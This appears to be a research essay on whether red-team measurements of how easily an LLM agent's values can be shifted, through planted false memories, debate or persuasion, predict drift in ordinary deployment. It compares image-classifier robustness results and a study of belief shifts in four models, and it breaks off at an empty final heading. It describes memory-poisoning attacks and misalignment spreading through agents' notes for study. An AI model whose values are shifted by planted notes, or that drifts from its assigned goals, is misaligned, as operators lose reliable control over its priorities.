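# Whether adversarial susceptibility to value change predicts drift without an adversary

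## What is being inferred, and why it might follow

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files, sending messages or placing orders. The priorities an agent shows in its work can change after its developer releases it. Safety testers often try to cause such a change by feeding the agent arguments, misleading documents or false memories, and they record how far its behaviour moves. The companies that run agents usually worry more about how far the behaviour will move over months of ordinary work, when nobody is trying to change it. It is unclear whether the testers' measurements predict this drift, though it is easy to read them as if they did.

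Suppose a company has an agent do its purchasing. The agent keeps a file of notes, which it reads before each task and adds to afterwards. Its instructions are to weigh price against the supplier's safety record, and at first it turns down a cheap but unsafe supplier in 90 of 100 trial purchases. A tester then adds a few false notes to the file, for instance that safety records are usually out of date and that the finance department has complained about costs. When the tester runs the 100 purchases again, the agent turns down the unsafe supplier in only 50. But the company will keep outsiders away from the file, and the agent will write every note itself. The company wants to know how a year of working from its own notes will affect the agent's choices.

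It might conclude from the test that the agent will lose no more than 40 points in a year of ordinary work. It might conclude that a rival agent that lost only 10 points in the same test will also lose fewer points in ordinary work. Or it might conclude that the loss in ordinary work will be a predictable fraction of the 40 points, such as a quarter. These conclusions need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

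### The terms

A language model responds to the text in its *context window*, the stretch of input it can take in at once. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, call the exchanges within one window a session and sort systems by how long they keep information. In a frozen system, nothing carries over. Some systems carry information from turn to turn but lose it when the session ends. Others have a *stored memory*, an external store that the agent can write to in one session and read in another. The purchasing agent's file is a simple example. Researchers are also working on systems whose parameters, the numbers set during training, keep changing during use.

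*Value drift* is a change over time in the goals, priorities or stances that an agent's behaviour shows, relative to its starting state. This definition applies whether or not the agent has anything internal that should be called a value. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, also used behaviour to measure what they call goal drift in agents that manage a simulated stock portfolio. They ran each agent in a neutral baseline and again under pressure, then compared the fraction of the available budget it invested in stocks that served its assigned goal. An agent that invests 80% of the budget this way in the baseline and 60% under pressure has a drift of 0.2.

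Drift is *induced* if someone deliberately causes it, as a test or an attack, and *natural* if it arises in use without anyone trying to cause it. Pacchiardi and colleagues make much the same distinction, and their examples show how similar the results can look from outside. In one, an attacker might make a series of harmless-looking requests for chemistry tutoring that gradually weaken a system's refusals. In the other, a medical system might learn from many sympathetic conversations, with no attacker involved, and get worse at reasoning about patients' privacy.

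A *push* is any single input that moves the measured values, whatever its source. The tester's false note about costs and a real complaint from the finance department are both pushes. The *horizon* is the number of steps, turns or tasks over which someone measures drift. A *seeded memory* is an entry that experimenters write into an agent's stored memory to see whether it changes later behaviour. An agent's *susceptibility* is the largest induced drift that a given test found in it, so it depends on the test. The purchasing agent's susceptibility was 40 points under one tester's handful of notes, but a more patient tester might have got 60.

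### Why memory makes the question pressing

The question hardly arises for an agent without memory. A user may argue it into an odd view, or it may reason its way there alone, but the view disappears when the chat ends. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post from the AI safety group Aether, makes this point and adds that persistent memory removes the protection, because an agent can save its conclusions and start later tasks from them.

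Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, doubts that anyone can neatly separate memories of useful facts from memories that affect an agent's values. Remembering which folder the reports go in is harmless. But if an agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or some AI systems, that belief changes which cases its instruction to be helpful and harmless to people applies to. An agent's work can also change its values. The Aether post compares agents that learn on the job with employees whose pay depends on billable hours, who can become less honest about how they spend their time. By default, nobody will choose an agent's tasks for their effect on its values, just as nobody chose billable hours for their effect on employees' character.

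Current safety testing mostly examines the agent as it is on release day. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the current process for a coding assistant, in which the developer trains it, freezes its weights, evaluates it and releases it, and users work with that frozen system for months. If a system keeps learning after release, users are no longer working with the system that was evaluated. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* reviewed AI companies' risk reports and found that only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed misalignment spreading during deployment. Redwood objected that even this report's overall assessment implicitly treated the model's initial motivations as representative of the whole deployment.

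Testing the later agent directly is hard. A tester can fill its memory with as many entries as a real deployment would produce, but Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that the tester may still be unable to reproduce the long chain of events that decided which memories survived. A short adversarial test is appealing because testers would not have to simulate a year of work if a few hostile notes could stand in for the worst that year might do.

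### The argument and the gap in it

No one seems to have published this argument explicitly for value drift, so the version here is a reconstruction. Its logic is familiar from research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who can make any change to a picture from a well-defined set. They argue that the classifier's robustness against that attacker is a lower bound on its robustness to every change in the set. This means that no change in the set can do more damage than the attacker's worst one.

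For agents, let a history $h$ be everything that reaches the agent over a fixed horizon, including instructions, users' messages, documents, the output of tools and the entries in its stored memory. Let $D(h)$ be the drift after that history. Write $A$ for the set of histories that the tester may use and $N$ for the set that deployment can produce. If every history in $N$ also belongs to $A$, then

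$$\max_{h \in A} D(h) \;\ge\; \max_{h \in N} D(h).$$

The history in $N$ with the most drift is also in $A$, so the maximum drift over $A$ is at least as large as the maximum over $N$. Similarly, the tallest person in a country is at least as tall as the tallest person in any of its towns. The argument is attractive largely because it needs no theory of how agents change.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same history can lead to different amounts of drift on different runs, and $D(h)$ has to be a summary such as the average. If it is the average, the inequality limits only average drift. A company that runs a thousand copies of the agent should expect some to drift more than the average, and would do better to define $D(h)$ as a level of drift that only one run in several thousand exceeds.

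A more serious problem is that no tester observes the maximum over $A$. The tester tries some histories and reports the largest drift among them, which is the susceptibility $S$. That gives a second inequality,

$$S \;\le\; \max_{h \in A} D(h),$$

and the two together do not yield the result that the company wants. Both $S$ and the worst natural drift lie at or below the same unknown number, and nothing follows about which of them is larger. Suppose that the worst possible notes would cost the purchasing agent 60 points, that the worst ordinary year would cost it 45, and that the tester's notes cost it 40. The theorem holds, and the company that takes 40 for a ceiling is still wrong.

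Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that even for image classifiers, finding the worst change exactly is intractable in general, and existing attacks are not optimal. A year of messages, documents and notes is a much larger space to search than the pixels of one picture. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a companion post to Aether's, also cites a warning from Pacchiardi and colleagues that small differences in the input to a system that learns may grow exponentially, and that the system may have several stable states. The histories that testers produce may then lead to only some of those states.

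*Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of attackers who write false information into agents' memories, generated its hostile content in one pass and did not adapt it to the agent's reactions. It therefore presents its results as "a lower bound on what is achievable". Because a stronger attack could have a larger effect, these results cannot set an upper limit on drift without an adversary.

The published work closest to the ceiling argument for agents is *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* (2026), a post by a research fellow working with staff of the UK AI Security Institute. It discusses tests in which evaluators give a model a transcript where it already appears to have misbehaved, then check whether it continues to do so. The post calls this method "an upper bound" for what a misaligned agent could do to an aligned one, and it recommends searching for the most effective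 contaminated material rather than relying on naturally occurring examples. The recommendation is sound, but "upper bound" is too strong, because the post also warns that models increasingly recognise such transcripts as planted, in which case the test might underestimate the risk in deployment.

### When the ceiling would hold

The ceiling claim is that natural drift will not exceed the induced drift found by a test. The argument supports this claim only if the set of histories available to the tester includes the deployment's histories, and the search comes close to the worst history in that set. The test and the deployment must also involve the same agent over the same horizon, with drift measured in the same way and in the same direction.

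The size of $A$ depends on the tester's access. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the way agents form memories, distinguishes testers who write the memory text directly from those who influence what an agent experiences, what feedback it gets, and which memories it keeps or in what order. Direct access makes $A$ much larger. A tester who can put any text into the purchasing agent's file can reproduce whatever the agent might have written itself, but only if the tester may write as much as a year's work would produce. A limit of five notes already leaves most of $N$ outside $A$.

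The argument doesn't need strict inclusion, only that for every ordinary history the tester has some allowed history that causes at least as much drift. Redwood Research relies on a similar idea when it discusses AI control, the design of safeguards that should work even if the AI is trying to defeat them. An AI that schemes from the start is strictly more dangerous than one whose values go bad through its memories, so safeguards that contain the schemer should also contain the other. Most tests with seeded memories have to rely on this weaker condition, because a handful of planted notes is not a year of work. But whether five hostile notes cause at least as much drift as 5,000 ordinary ones is an empirical question about the agent.

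A test over ten tasks can only show how much an agent drifts over ten tasks. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that an evaluation should match the claimed mechanism. For persistent influence, this means testing whole histories and varying repetition, order, pauses between sessions and memory settings. The paper also recommends testing the deployed configuration, because instructions and memory defaults can change how a fixed model behaves. If the company replaces the underlying model in month five, the old test no longer covers the agent it is running.

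The condition on the measure is easy to break without noticing. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether biased memories lead agents to choose worse settings for their tools. It scored the effect as $\Delta = r_b - r_n$, the rate of degraded settings with biased memories minus the rate with neutral ones. This score is right for measuring what the bias adds but wrong for a ceiling, because the subtraction removes the change that comes from having memories at all, which a deployer also cares about. If $r_b$ were 30% and $r_n$ were 12%, a deployment with a rate of 20% would stay below $r_b$ but exceed $\Delta$, which would be 18%.

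The score that Arike and colleagues use counts only movement away from the assigned goal and records movement towards it as zero. Similarly, a test that pushes the purchasing agent towards cheapness does not measure how far it might drift towards excessive caution and end up refusing every supplier.

### Ceiling, ranking and size

The ranking claim is that agents with more induced drift also have more natural drift. The size claim is that one can calculate the amount of natural drift from the amount of induced drift. Neither claim follows from the inequality, as three hypothetical agents show.

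| Agent | Induced drift found by the test (points) | Natural drift after a year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 5 |
| Q | 40 | 20 |
| R | 25 | 15 |

The ceiling holds for every agent in the table. But a buyer who chose an agent by this test would still pick R and reject P, even though P drifts least in ordinary work. The size claim also fails, because natural drift is about 8% of induced drift for P, 50% for Q and 60% for R.

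The numbers are made up, but it is easy to imagine agents that would produce them. P might believe anything it finds in its notes but write only about prices and dates. R might distrust notes it does not recognise but fill its file with reflections on what the company really wants, and later be influenced by them. An agent helps to produce its own history, so two agents in the same job do not face the same set $N$.

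The ceiling can also fail when the ranking and the size estimate hold. If three agents show induced drift of 10, 20 and 30 points and natural drift of 15, 30 and 45, induced drift ranks the agents correctly, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives their natural drift exactly. But natural drift exceeds induced drift in all three, so induced drift is not a ceiling. A short test followed by a long deployment could produce this pattern.

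So the claims need separate support. The ceiling claim rests on the conditions above. The ranking claim requires some common trait, perhaps a general readiness to go along with whatever is in the context window, that governs drift both under attack and in ordinary work. The size claim requires the most evidence, including a measured relation between the two kinds of drift that is stable across agents and jobs. A ceiling helps in deciding whether to release an agent at all, a ranking in choosing an agent or safeguard, and a size in deciding how often to clear an agent's memory. Pacchiardi and colleagues ask how probable undesirable behaviour is under typical inputs and, separately, how easily an adversary can bring it about. It seems right to keep those questions apart until someone has shown how the answers relate.

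### Low scores and high scores

A low score on a strong adversarial test is more informative about natural drift than a high score. If the test meets the conditions and finds at most 5 points of drift, every ordinary history has to stay at or below about 5. If it finds 60, some history causes 60 points of drift, but deployment may never produce that history, so natural drift could be anywhere from 0 to 60.

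A low score loses this advantage when the test is weak, because it may only mean that the tester gave up early. A high score, even on a weak test, still proves that the agent can move that far. It is also useful in practice, because the tester can examine the note that caused the change and consider whether ordinary work would ever produce a similar one. Low scores may be rare anyway, since *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* found the effect in every model it tested.

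Results from attacks might not carry over to ordinary use, because the largest effects may come from inputs that ordinary use never produces. The ceiling could then be correct but much too high to be useful, and the ranking could reflect a weakness that never matters in practice.

The other objection is that ordinary use can expose an agent to thousands of weak pushes in the same direction, because they come from the same users, the same incentives or the agent's own earlier notes. Together, these could change its values more than a few strong pushes did in a short test, and the ceiling inferred from that test would then be too low.

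## Image classifiers under attack and under ordinary change

Researchers have tested image classifiers against deliberate attacks since at least 2014, and have also tested them on new, unaltered photographs. No other kind of AI system has such a long record of both kinds of test. The comparisons below date from 2015 to 2022 and describe the classifiers of that time.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to a picture, possibly too faint for a person to notice, that an attacker calculates from the classifier to change its answer. In a *natural distribution shift*, the classifier is given pictures that differ from those it was trained on, such as ones with unfamiliar backgrounds or objects seen from odd angles, but nobody designed the differences to cause mistakes.

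Image classifiers have no values, and their parameters stay fixed during testing, so the experiments measure lost accuracy rather than value drift. But in both cases, the question is whether damage under attack predicts damage in ordinary use.

### How much weaker noise is than an attack

Random noise is the simplest stand-in for change without an adversary, and for a simple classifier one can calculate how it compares with an attack. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of $d = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ numbers. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

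$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

Suppose the answer is "cat" when this score is positive and "dog" when it is negative, and that the picture $x$ has a positive score. Adding a change $r$ to the picture changes the score by $w \cdot r$. The attacker wants the shortest $r$ that brings the score down to zero, where the length $\|r\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The most efficient choice points $r$ directly against $w$, and the length it needs is

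$$\|r^*\| = \frac{f(x)}{\|w\|}.$$

Now let noise push the picture a distance $t$ in a random direction $v$, where $v$ has length 1. Only the part of $v$ that lies along $w$ affects the score. One can split $v$ into $d$ perpendicular parts, one of them along $w$, and by Pythagoras the squares of their lengths add up to 1. A random direction favours none of the parts, so the square of the part along $w$ averages $1/d$, and its length is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The noise therefore moves the score by about $t\|w\|/\sqrt{d}$, and to reach zero it needs

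$$t \approx \sqrt{d}\,\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|} = \sqrt{d}\,\|r^*\|.$$

For a picture of this size, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so the noise has to be about 388 times as long as the attacker's change.

This figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Half of all random directions raise the score, and noise of that length flips the answer in only about 16% of draws. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves bounds that depend on the tolerated flip rate. At a rate of 1%, they put the noise length between about 119 and 414 times the attacker's.

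In this idealised case all three claims hold. Noise cannot move the score further than an attack of the same length, so the attack sets an upper limit on the effect of noise, though the limit is hundreds of times too high. That factor is the same for every linear classifier that takes pictures of this size, so attack results rank the classifiers correctly and give the size of the effect of noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to classifiers with curved boundaries between answers, provided the curvature is small enough. They reported that their estimates fitted the deep networks of the time very accurately.

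### From noise to new photographs

Unlike adding random noise, moving a chair from a showroom to a kitchen changes thousands of pixels together, in ways that depend on the light, the angle and the background. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to ordinary changes like this. They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

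The artificial conditions included adversarial perturbations and corruptions such as blur and simulated fog. The strongest attack of one type could change each colour value by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255. For natural change, Taori and colleagues used only unmodified images. One set was ImageNetV2, an attempt to collect a new ImageNet test set in the same way as the original. Another was ObjectNet, which shows objects in various household scenes.

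A classifier that is better in general will usually also do better on new photographs, and this complicates any comparison. Taori and colleagues give the example of one classifier that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second still has the higher accuracy on the new photographs, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. To separate robustness from general quality, they fitted a trend to 78 classifiers that had received no special robustness training. The trend $\beta$ gives the accuracy one would expect on the new photographs from a classifier's accuracy on the standard test. *Effective robustness* is the amount by which a classifier beats that expectation:

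$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the new photographs.

Robustness to attacks had almost no relation to effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of −0.05. The correlation for robustness to the corruptions was 0.24. On three other sets of new photographs, the correlation for attacks ranged from −0.26 to 0.36. In the same results, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used design, fell from 76% to 21% under attack, while that of a version trained to resist attacks fell only from 54.7% to 53.1%. These losses differed by more than 50 points, but the two classifiers' effective robustness on ImageNetV2 differed by only half a point, at −0.8 and −0.3 points respectively.

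The ranking claim held for one kind of natural change. Taori and colleagues also tested classifiers on groups of neighbouring video frames, which look nearly identical to a person, and counted a classifier as wrong if it misclassified any frame in the group. The correlation with robustness to attacks was 0.84 on one set of videos and 0.70 on the other. It is unsurprising that the attack test worked best here, because this change most resembled an attack. The differences between pictures were small, and the score depended on the worst picture. Even so, ResNet-50 classifiers trained against attacks were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version on the worst frames of one set, because the training had lowered their overall accuracy.

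Accuracy on the standard test was a much better predictor. Among classifiers without robustness training, it accounted for nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and about 95% on ObjectNet. If agents behave similarly, a buyer might learn more about natural drift from how well an agent does its ordinary work than from how it reacts to hostile notes. Image results alone can't establish that, but it would be easy to check.

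### When training against attacks makes things worse

A near-zero correlation suggests that attack tests don't predict how a classifier handles ordinary change. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found a mechanism that can make such tests misleading. They studied adversarial training, in which developers attack the training pictures and teach the classifier to label them correctly anyway.

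A classifier can recognise a water bird by its beak and feet or by the water behind it. The background is a *spurious feature*, one that usually accompanies the right answer without determining it. Moayeri and colleagues show that adversarial training can increase reliance on such features. An attacker limited to a change of length $\epsilon$ can shift the output of a linear predictor with weights $\theta$ by at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|$. Suppose that one number represents the bird's feet and another the background, and that the two are usually almost equal. A predictor that puts a weight of 1 on the feet has $\|\theta\| = 1$. A predictor that puts a weight of ½ on each makes nearly the same predictions, but has $\|\theta\| = \sqrt{1/4 + 1/4} \approx 0.71$, so the attacker can shift its output by 29% less. Training against this attacker therefore favours using the background, which makes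 the predictor less reliable when a water bird stands on land.

The effect depends on how the attacker is limited. If the attacker can change every number by up to $\epsilon$, the maximum shift is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for both predictors, so using the background gives no protection. Moayeri and colleagues find that in this case reliance on spurious features grows only if those features vary on a larger scale than the ones that matter.

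They then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets. These classifiers did worse on ObjectNet than their lower general accuracy would explain, but not on blurred and noisy versions of ImageNet pictures, which keep their usual backgrounds. In another test, the researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same class and onto random ones. With random backgrounds, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and the version trained most strongly against attacks with a limit on the overall length of the change lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten classifiers with that type of training had a larger gap than the ordinary ones, but only five of the ten trained against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel value did. The theory also assumes that useful and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is often untrue of real pictures.

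Adversarial training doesn't always hurt performance under ordinary change. Taori and colleagues found that one adversarially trained classifier beat the trend by 22.7 points on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Any harm comes from training against attacks, so a company that only measures an agent's susceptibility doesn't change the agent. The risk arises if developers train agents to do well on the susceptibility test and buyers then take the improved score as a sign of low natural drift.

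In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) report accuracies that bear directly on the ceiling claim. They trained classifiers on several types of image, then tested them on a type left out of training. Their datasets included PACS, which ranges from photographs to sketches, and TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife pictures from cameras in different places. They also attacked the classifiers on the types used in training, with changes of up to 2 steps in 255. Subtracting the accuracies gives the loss from each kind of change, in percentage points. The attack-trained classifiers in the table used TRADES, the stronger of two training methods.

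| Dataset | Ordinary classifier: attack | Ordinary classifier: unseen type | Attack-trained classifier: attack | Attack-trained classifier: unseen type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 93 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| OfficeHome | 77 | 18 | 15 | 21 |
| VLCS | 84 | 10 | 16 | 9 |
| TerraIncognita | 87 | 43 | 11 | 45 |

For the ordinary classifiers, the attack did far more damage than the unseen images, as the ceiling claim would predict. For the attack-trained classifiers, the unseen images did more damage than the attack on three of the four datasets, including four times as much on TerraIncognita. With the weaker training method, the attack and the unseen images did about equal damage on PACS and OfficeHome. Some unseen types may be harder to classify, but the results still count against the ceiling claim, which was supposed to cover those types.

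The theorem behind the ceiling still holds, because it covers only changes within the attacker's limits, and a picture from an unfamiliar wildlife camera differs from familiar pictures by far more than that. The ceiling seemed to hold for the ordinary classifiers only because they were so weak against attack that their attack loss exceeded every other loss. A low susceptibility score could mislead an agent's buyer in the same way if the notes used in the test were unlike those the agent writes in its work.

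### Inputs that ordinary use never produces

The 388-fold gap illustrates a general objection to using attacks to predict ordinary behavior. An attacker searches for the most damaging input, and ordinary use may never produce anything like it.

Suppose that a deployment produces the history $h$, with its drift $D(h)$, with probability $p(h)$. Average natural drift is then

$$\sum_h p(h)\,D(h).$$

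Susceptibility depends on $D$ at one history, the worst that the tester found. If that history has zero probability in deployment, it contributes nothing to the sum, so a developer could reduce the agent's drift there from 60 points to none without changing natural drift. Two agents could also behave identically in every ordinary history and have very different susceptibilities.

A search can find inputs that would practically never occur by chance. In the linear classifier above, random noise has less than a 1 in $10^{300}$ chance of moving the score even a tenth as far as an attack of the same length. The purchasing agent's tester might use an automated search to find a strange string of characters that makes the agent ignore safety records. A rival agent might be immune to that string. That difference matters if outsiders can write to the agents' files, but neither agent will ever write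 the string in its own notes.

The objection most damages the ranking and size claims, because both need attack results to vary with something that matters in ordinary work. It does not refute the ceiling claim, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary change is mild. The wildlife pictures were ordinary too, and they lowered the attack-trained classifiers' accuracy more than the attack did.

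A tester could restrict the attacker to plausible inputs, using only memories in plain language, about the agent's actual work, that the agent might have written itself. If one of those memories causes a large change, nobody can dismiss the change as an artefact of the search. The video test of Taori and colleagues worked this way, since every frame was real and only the choice of the worst one was adversarial.

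Restricting an attacker reduces its advantage over random noise but doesn't eliminate it. Fawzi and colleagues considered an attacker who can choose the best change within $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$. For a linear classifier, this attacker needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as an unrestricted attacker's. With 1% of the directions, the factor is only 10, compared with about 388 for random noise. Plausible memories are not random directions, but the result suggests that even a limited choice of inputs, such as picking the worst of 1,000 believable notes, gives an attacker a large advantage over chance.

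The drawback of the restriction is that the result now depends on how well the permitted inputs cover real use. A tester who writes 200 believable notes about prices and safety records learns little about what the agent will do after a supplier apologises for an accident, or after a month of late deliveries. If the agent's own notes go beyond what the tester thought plausible, the ceiling no longer applies to them. Loosening the restriction improves coverage but allows the strange inputs again.

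Results also depend on which system the tester used to select the inputs. ImageNet-A, another of the natural image sets, contains real photographs that its creators kept because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among stronger classifiers, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. The set was hard largely because its creators had selected photographs that one classifier got wrong. If testers collect believable notes that mislead one agent and then use them to compare several, the first agent may look worse than it is.

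A tester could check the coverage by comparing the permitted notes with a sample of the notes agents write in ordinary use. That would make the reply much stronger, but it requires observing ordinary use, which the short test was meant to avoid.

### What does not carry over to agents

The calculations for images depend on a distance between pictures. Even for images, researchers do not fully agree on which distance to use, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list alternatives based on human perception or on the structure of the data. Still, anyone can state an attacker's limit in pixels and check whether noise stays within it.

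Researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two agents' histories. "Reject suppliers without a certificate" and "Accept suppliers without a certificate" differ by one word but have opposite effects, while two notes with no words in common can contain the same instruction. It is even less clear how far one false note is from 5,000 true ones. Without such a measure, researchers can't establish that an attack and a year of ordinary work are equally large changes, and they have no equivalent of $\sqrt{d}$ for converting the effect of one into the effect of the other.

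Agents also have memory, so a mistake recorded in an agent's notes may affect its next task. When a fixed classifier mislabels a photograph, the mistake does not affect how it labels the next one, which lets researchers test thousands of pictures separately and average the results. These image tests each cover a single picture, or at most a few neighbouring frames, so they do not show whether small errors would build up in a system that remembers them.

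## Beliefs after deliberate persuasion and after ordinary reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how far earlier text in a language model's context window moves its positions on moral, safety and political questions. In one half of the experiment, a second model tried to change the tested model's answers by arguing with it. In the other half, the tested model read a political text or researched one on the web, and nobody argued with it. Four models went through both halves, so we can use their results to check the ceiling, ranking and size claims, but only for drift within a session, because the text built up in the context window and not in stored memory.

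### How the experiment worked

The researchers asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context window with text, and then asked the question again. Their main score is the percentage of questions on which the model switched sides. They also had models rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, and measured how many points a model moved away from its starting side.

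The half on deliberate persuasion had two tasks. In a debate, two models took opposite sides of a question and tried to convince each other. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's answer with a single technique: presenting facts, appealing to values, pointing to social norms, arousing empathy or citing respected people. Some of the questions were requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse, such as a request for a guide to giving presents to public officials under an imaginary law. The rest were moral dilemmas, such as whether a city should let street artists perform with amplified sound without the required permit.

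In the reading task, the model received up to 80,000 words of a political text and had to summarise its spirit. The 14 texts, half leaning conservative and half progressive, included Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. In the research task, an agent looked up the same works on the web and wrote a summary. Before and after each task, the model answered 51 survey questions on policies such as gun control and a ban on single-use plastics.

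Geng and colleagues also measured actions, since a model might repeat its old answer but act differently. For dilemmas, they asked the model what it would do. For political topics, they gave it simulated tools, and GPT-5-mini judged which position the tested model's choices reflected. In one task, the tested model staffed a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny a traveller with missing documents. The judge took a denial as support for stricter immigration controls. This inference is weak because an official with no view on immigration might also turn away someone without papers.

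### The ceiling holds on average but fails for some books

The table shows how often the four models switched sides. The "strongest" column gives each model's highest score across the debate and the five persuasion techniques, which is the measure of susceptibility in this test. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Debate (%) | Strongest (%) | Reading (%) | Research (%) | Debate ÷ reading |
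|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 24.9 | 29.3 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

As the ceiling claim predicts, debate changed every model's beliefs more than reading did, and reading changed them more than research did. The same was true of actions, though the margin between debate and reading was small for GPT-OSS-120B, which changed 17.8% of its actions after debate and 15.6% after reading.

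But the reading scores are averages over 14 texts, whose effects varied widely. Claude-4-Sonnet switched sides on 43.2% of the survey questions after Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, on 41.2% after *The Conservative Mind* and on 33.3% after Michael Oakeshott's *On Being Conservative*. All three figures exceed the 29.3% for the most effective persuasion technique. On the agreement scale, the shift was 27.8 points after *The Conservative Mind* and at most 19.6 after debate or persuasion.

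The ceiling therefore depends on what the model reads. Averaging the paper's figures for single texts gives Claude a shift of 27.5% on the seven conservative texts and 9.3% on the seven progressive ones. A Claude agent that worked mainly with conservative political writing would drift more than Claude did in the debate test. GPT-5 did not have this problem, because its largest shift from a single text was 31.4%, well below its 54.7% in debate.

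Geng and colleagues attribute the gap between conservative and progressive texts to the models' starting positions. The models leaned progressive on the survey, so they had more room to shift toward conservative answers. GPT-5, for example, initially gave a conservative answer to only about 11 of the 51 questions.

### The size of the shift is harder to predict

For GPT-5, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, the debate shift was roughly four times the reading shift. A rule based on these three models, dividing the debate shift by about 3.7, would predict a reading shift of 6.7% for Claude, but its actual reading shift was 18.4%.

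The ratio of debate's effect to research's effect varies even more, from 2.3 for Claude to 32 for GPT-5, again calculated from the paper's figures. Geng and colleagues suspect that research had less effect partly because providers' copyright rules led the agents to collect short excerpts instead of whole texts. If so, a company could increase drift considerably by letting its agent read full documents, and a ratio measured under the old rules would no longer apply.

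GPT-5's reading shift is also uncertain. The paper's summary table gives 13.5%, but the results for the 14 separate texts average 10.4%. For Claude, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Grok-4, the averages match the table. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok took part only in the reading and research. If 10.4% is used, GPT-5's ratio of debate to reading rises to 5.3, and the apparent agreement among the three models' ratios mostly disappears.

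### Four models cannot settle the ranking

To test the ranking claim, one can list the models by their debate shift, list them again by their reading shift and compare the order. The *rank correlation* is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ models without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's places in the two lists. In debate, the order is GPT-5, DeepSeek, Claude, GPT-OSS. In reading, it is Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS. The differences are 1, 1, 2 and 0, their squares add up to 6, and the rank correlation is $1 - 36/60 = +0.4$. The same calculation for debate and research gives −0.4. For actions, the correlation between debate and either undirected task is exactly 0.

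A buyer can't learn much from any of these numbers. If GPT-5's reading shift is 10.4% instead of 13.5%, the rank correlation falls from +0.4 to +0.2. With Claude excluded and the published 13.5% kept, the other three models rank in the same order in debate and reading, so the correlation is 1.

Even a perfect match among four models would be weak evidence. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders. If debate and reading were unrelated, each order would be equally likely, so a perfect match and a perfect reversal would each have a 1 in 24 chance. The two-sided *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme in either direction by chance, is therefore $2/24 = 0.083$. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05, so no result from four models could have passed.

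A standard approximation shows how many models a useful test would need. Suppose the true correlation is $r$, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 0.05 level. The number of models they need is about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2 + 3.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a correlation of 0.6, the denominator is 0.693 and the result is about 19.3, so the test needs about 20 models. Rank correlations are slightly less precise than ordinary ones and may require one more model. Detecting a true correlation of 0.4 would require about 47 models. Twenty models from three developers might not be enough, because models with similar training probably react similarly and provide less information than independent ones.

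Panels of this size are feasible. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured character changes in 23 models during long coding sessions, and *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested the political positions of 66 models.

### Different questions in the two halves

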